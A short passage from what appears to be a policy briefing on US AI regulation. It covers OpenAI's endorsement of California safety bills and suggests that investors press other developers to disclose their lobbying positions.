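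In the United States, the companies have moved faster than the government. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to supporting mandatory national safety requirements and endorses four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to back. He attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported the following week that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Even the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked developers not to wait for governments to catch up, and to reach an agreement that third parties can verify, according to a California State Senate press release.

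This gives investors a specific request that developers can answer quickly. Investors could ask Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic whether they support the bills that OpenAI has endorsed, and ask all four to publish their lobbying positions and those of their trade associations. Similar requests about climate lobbying succeeded in one of PRI's projects and, within about a year, at Unilever. A developer whose chief executive has called for regulation would find it awkward to refuse, and outsiders could compare its lobbying with its speeches in an afternoon.
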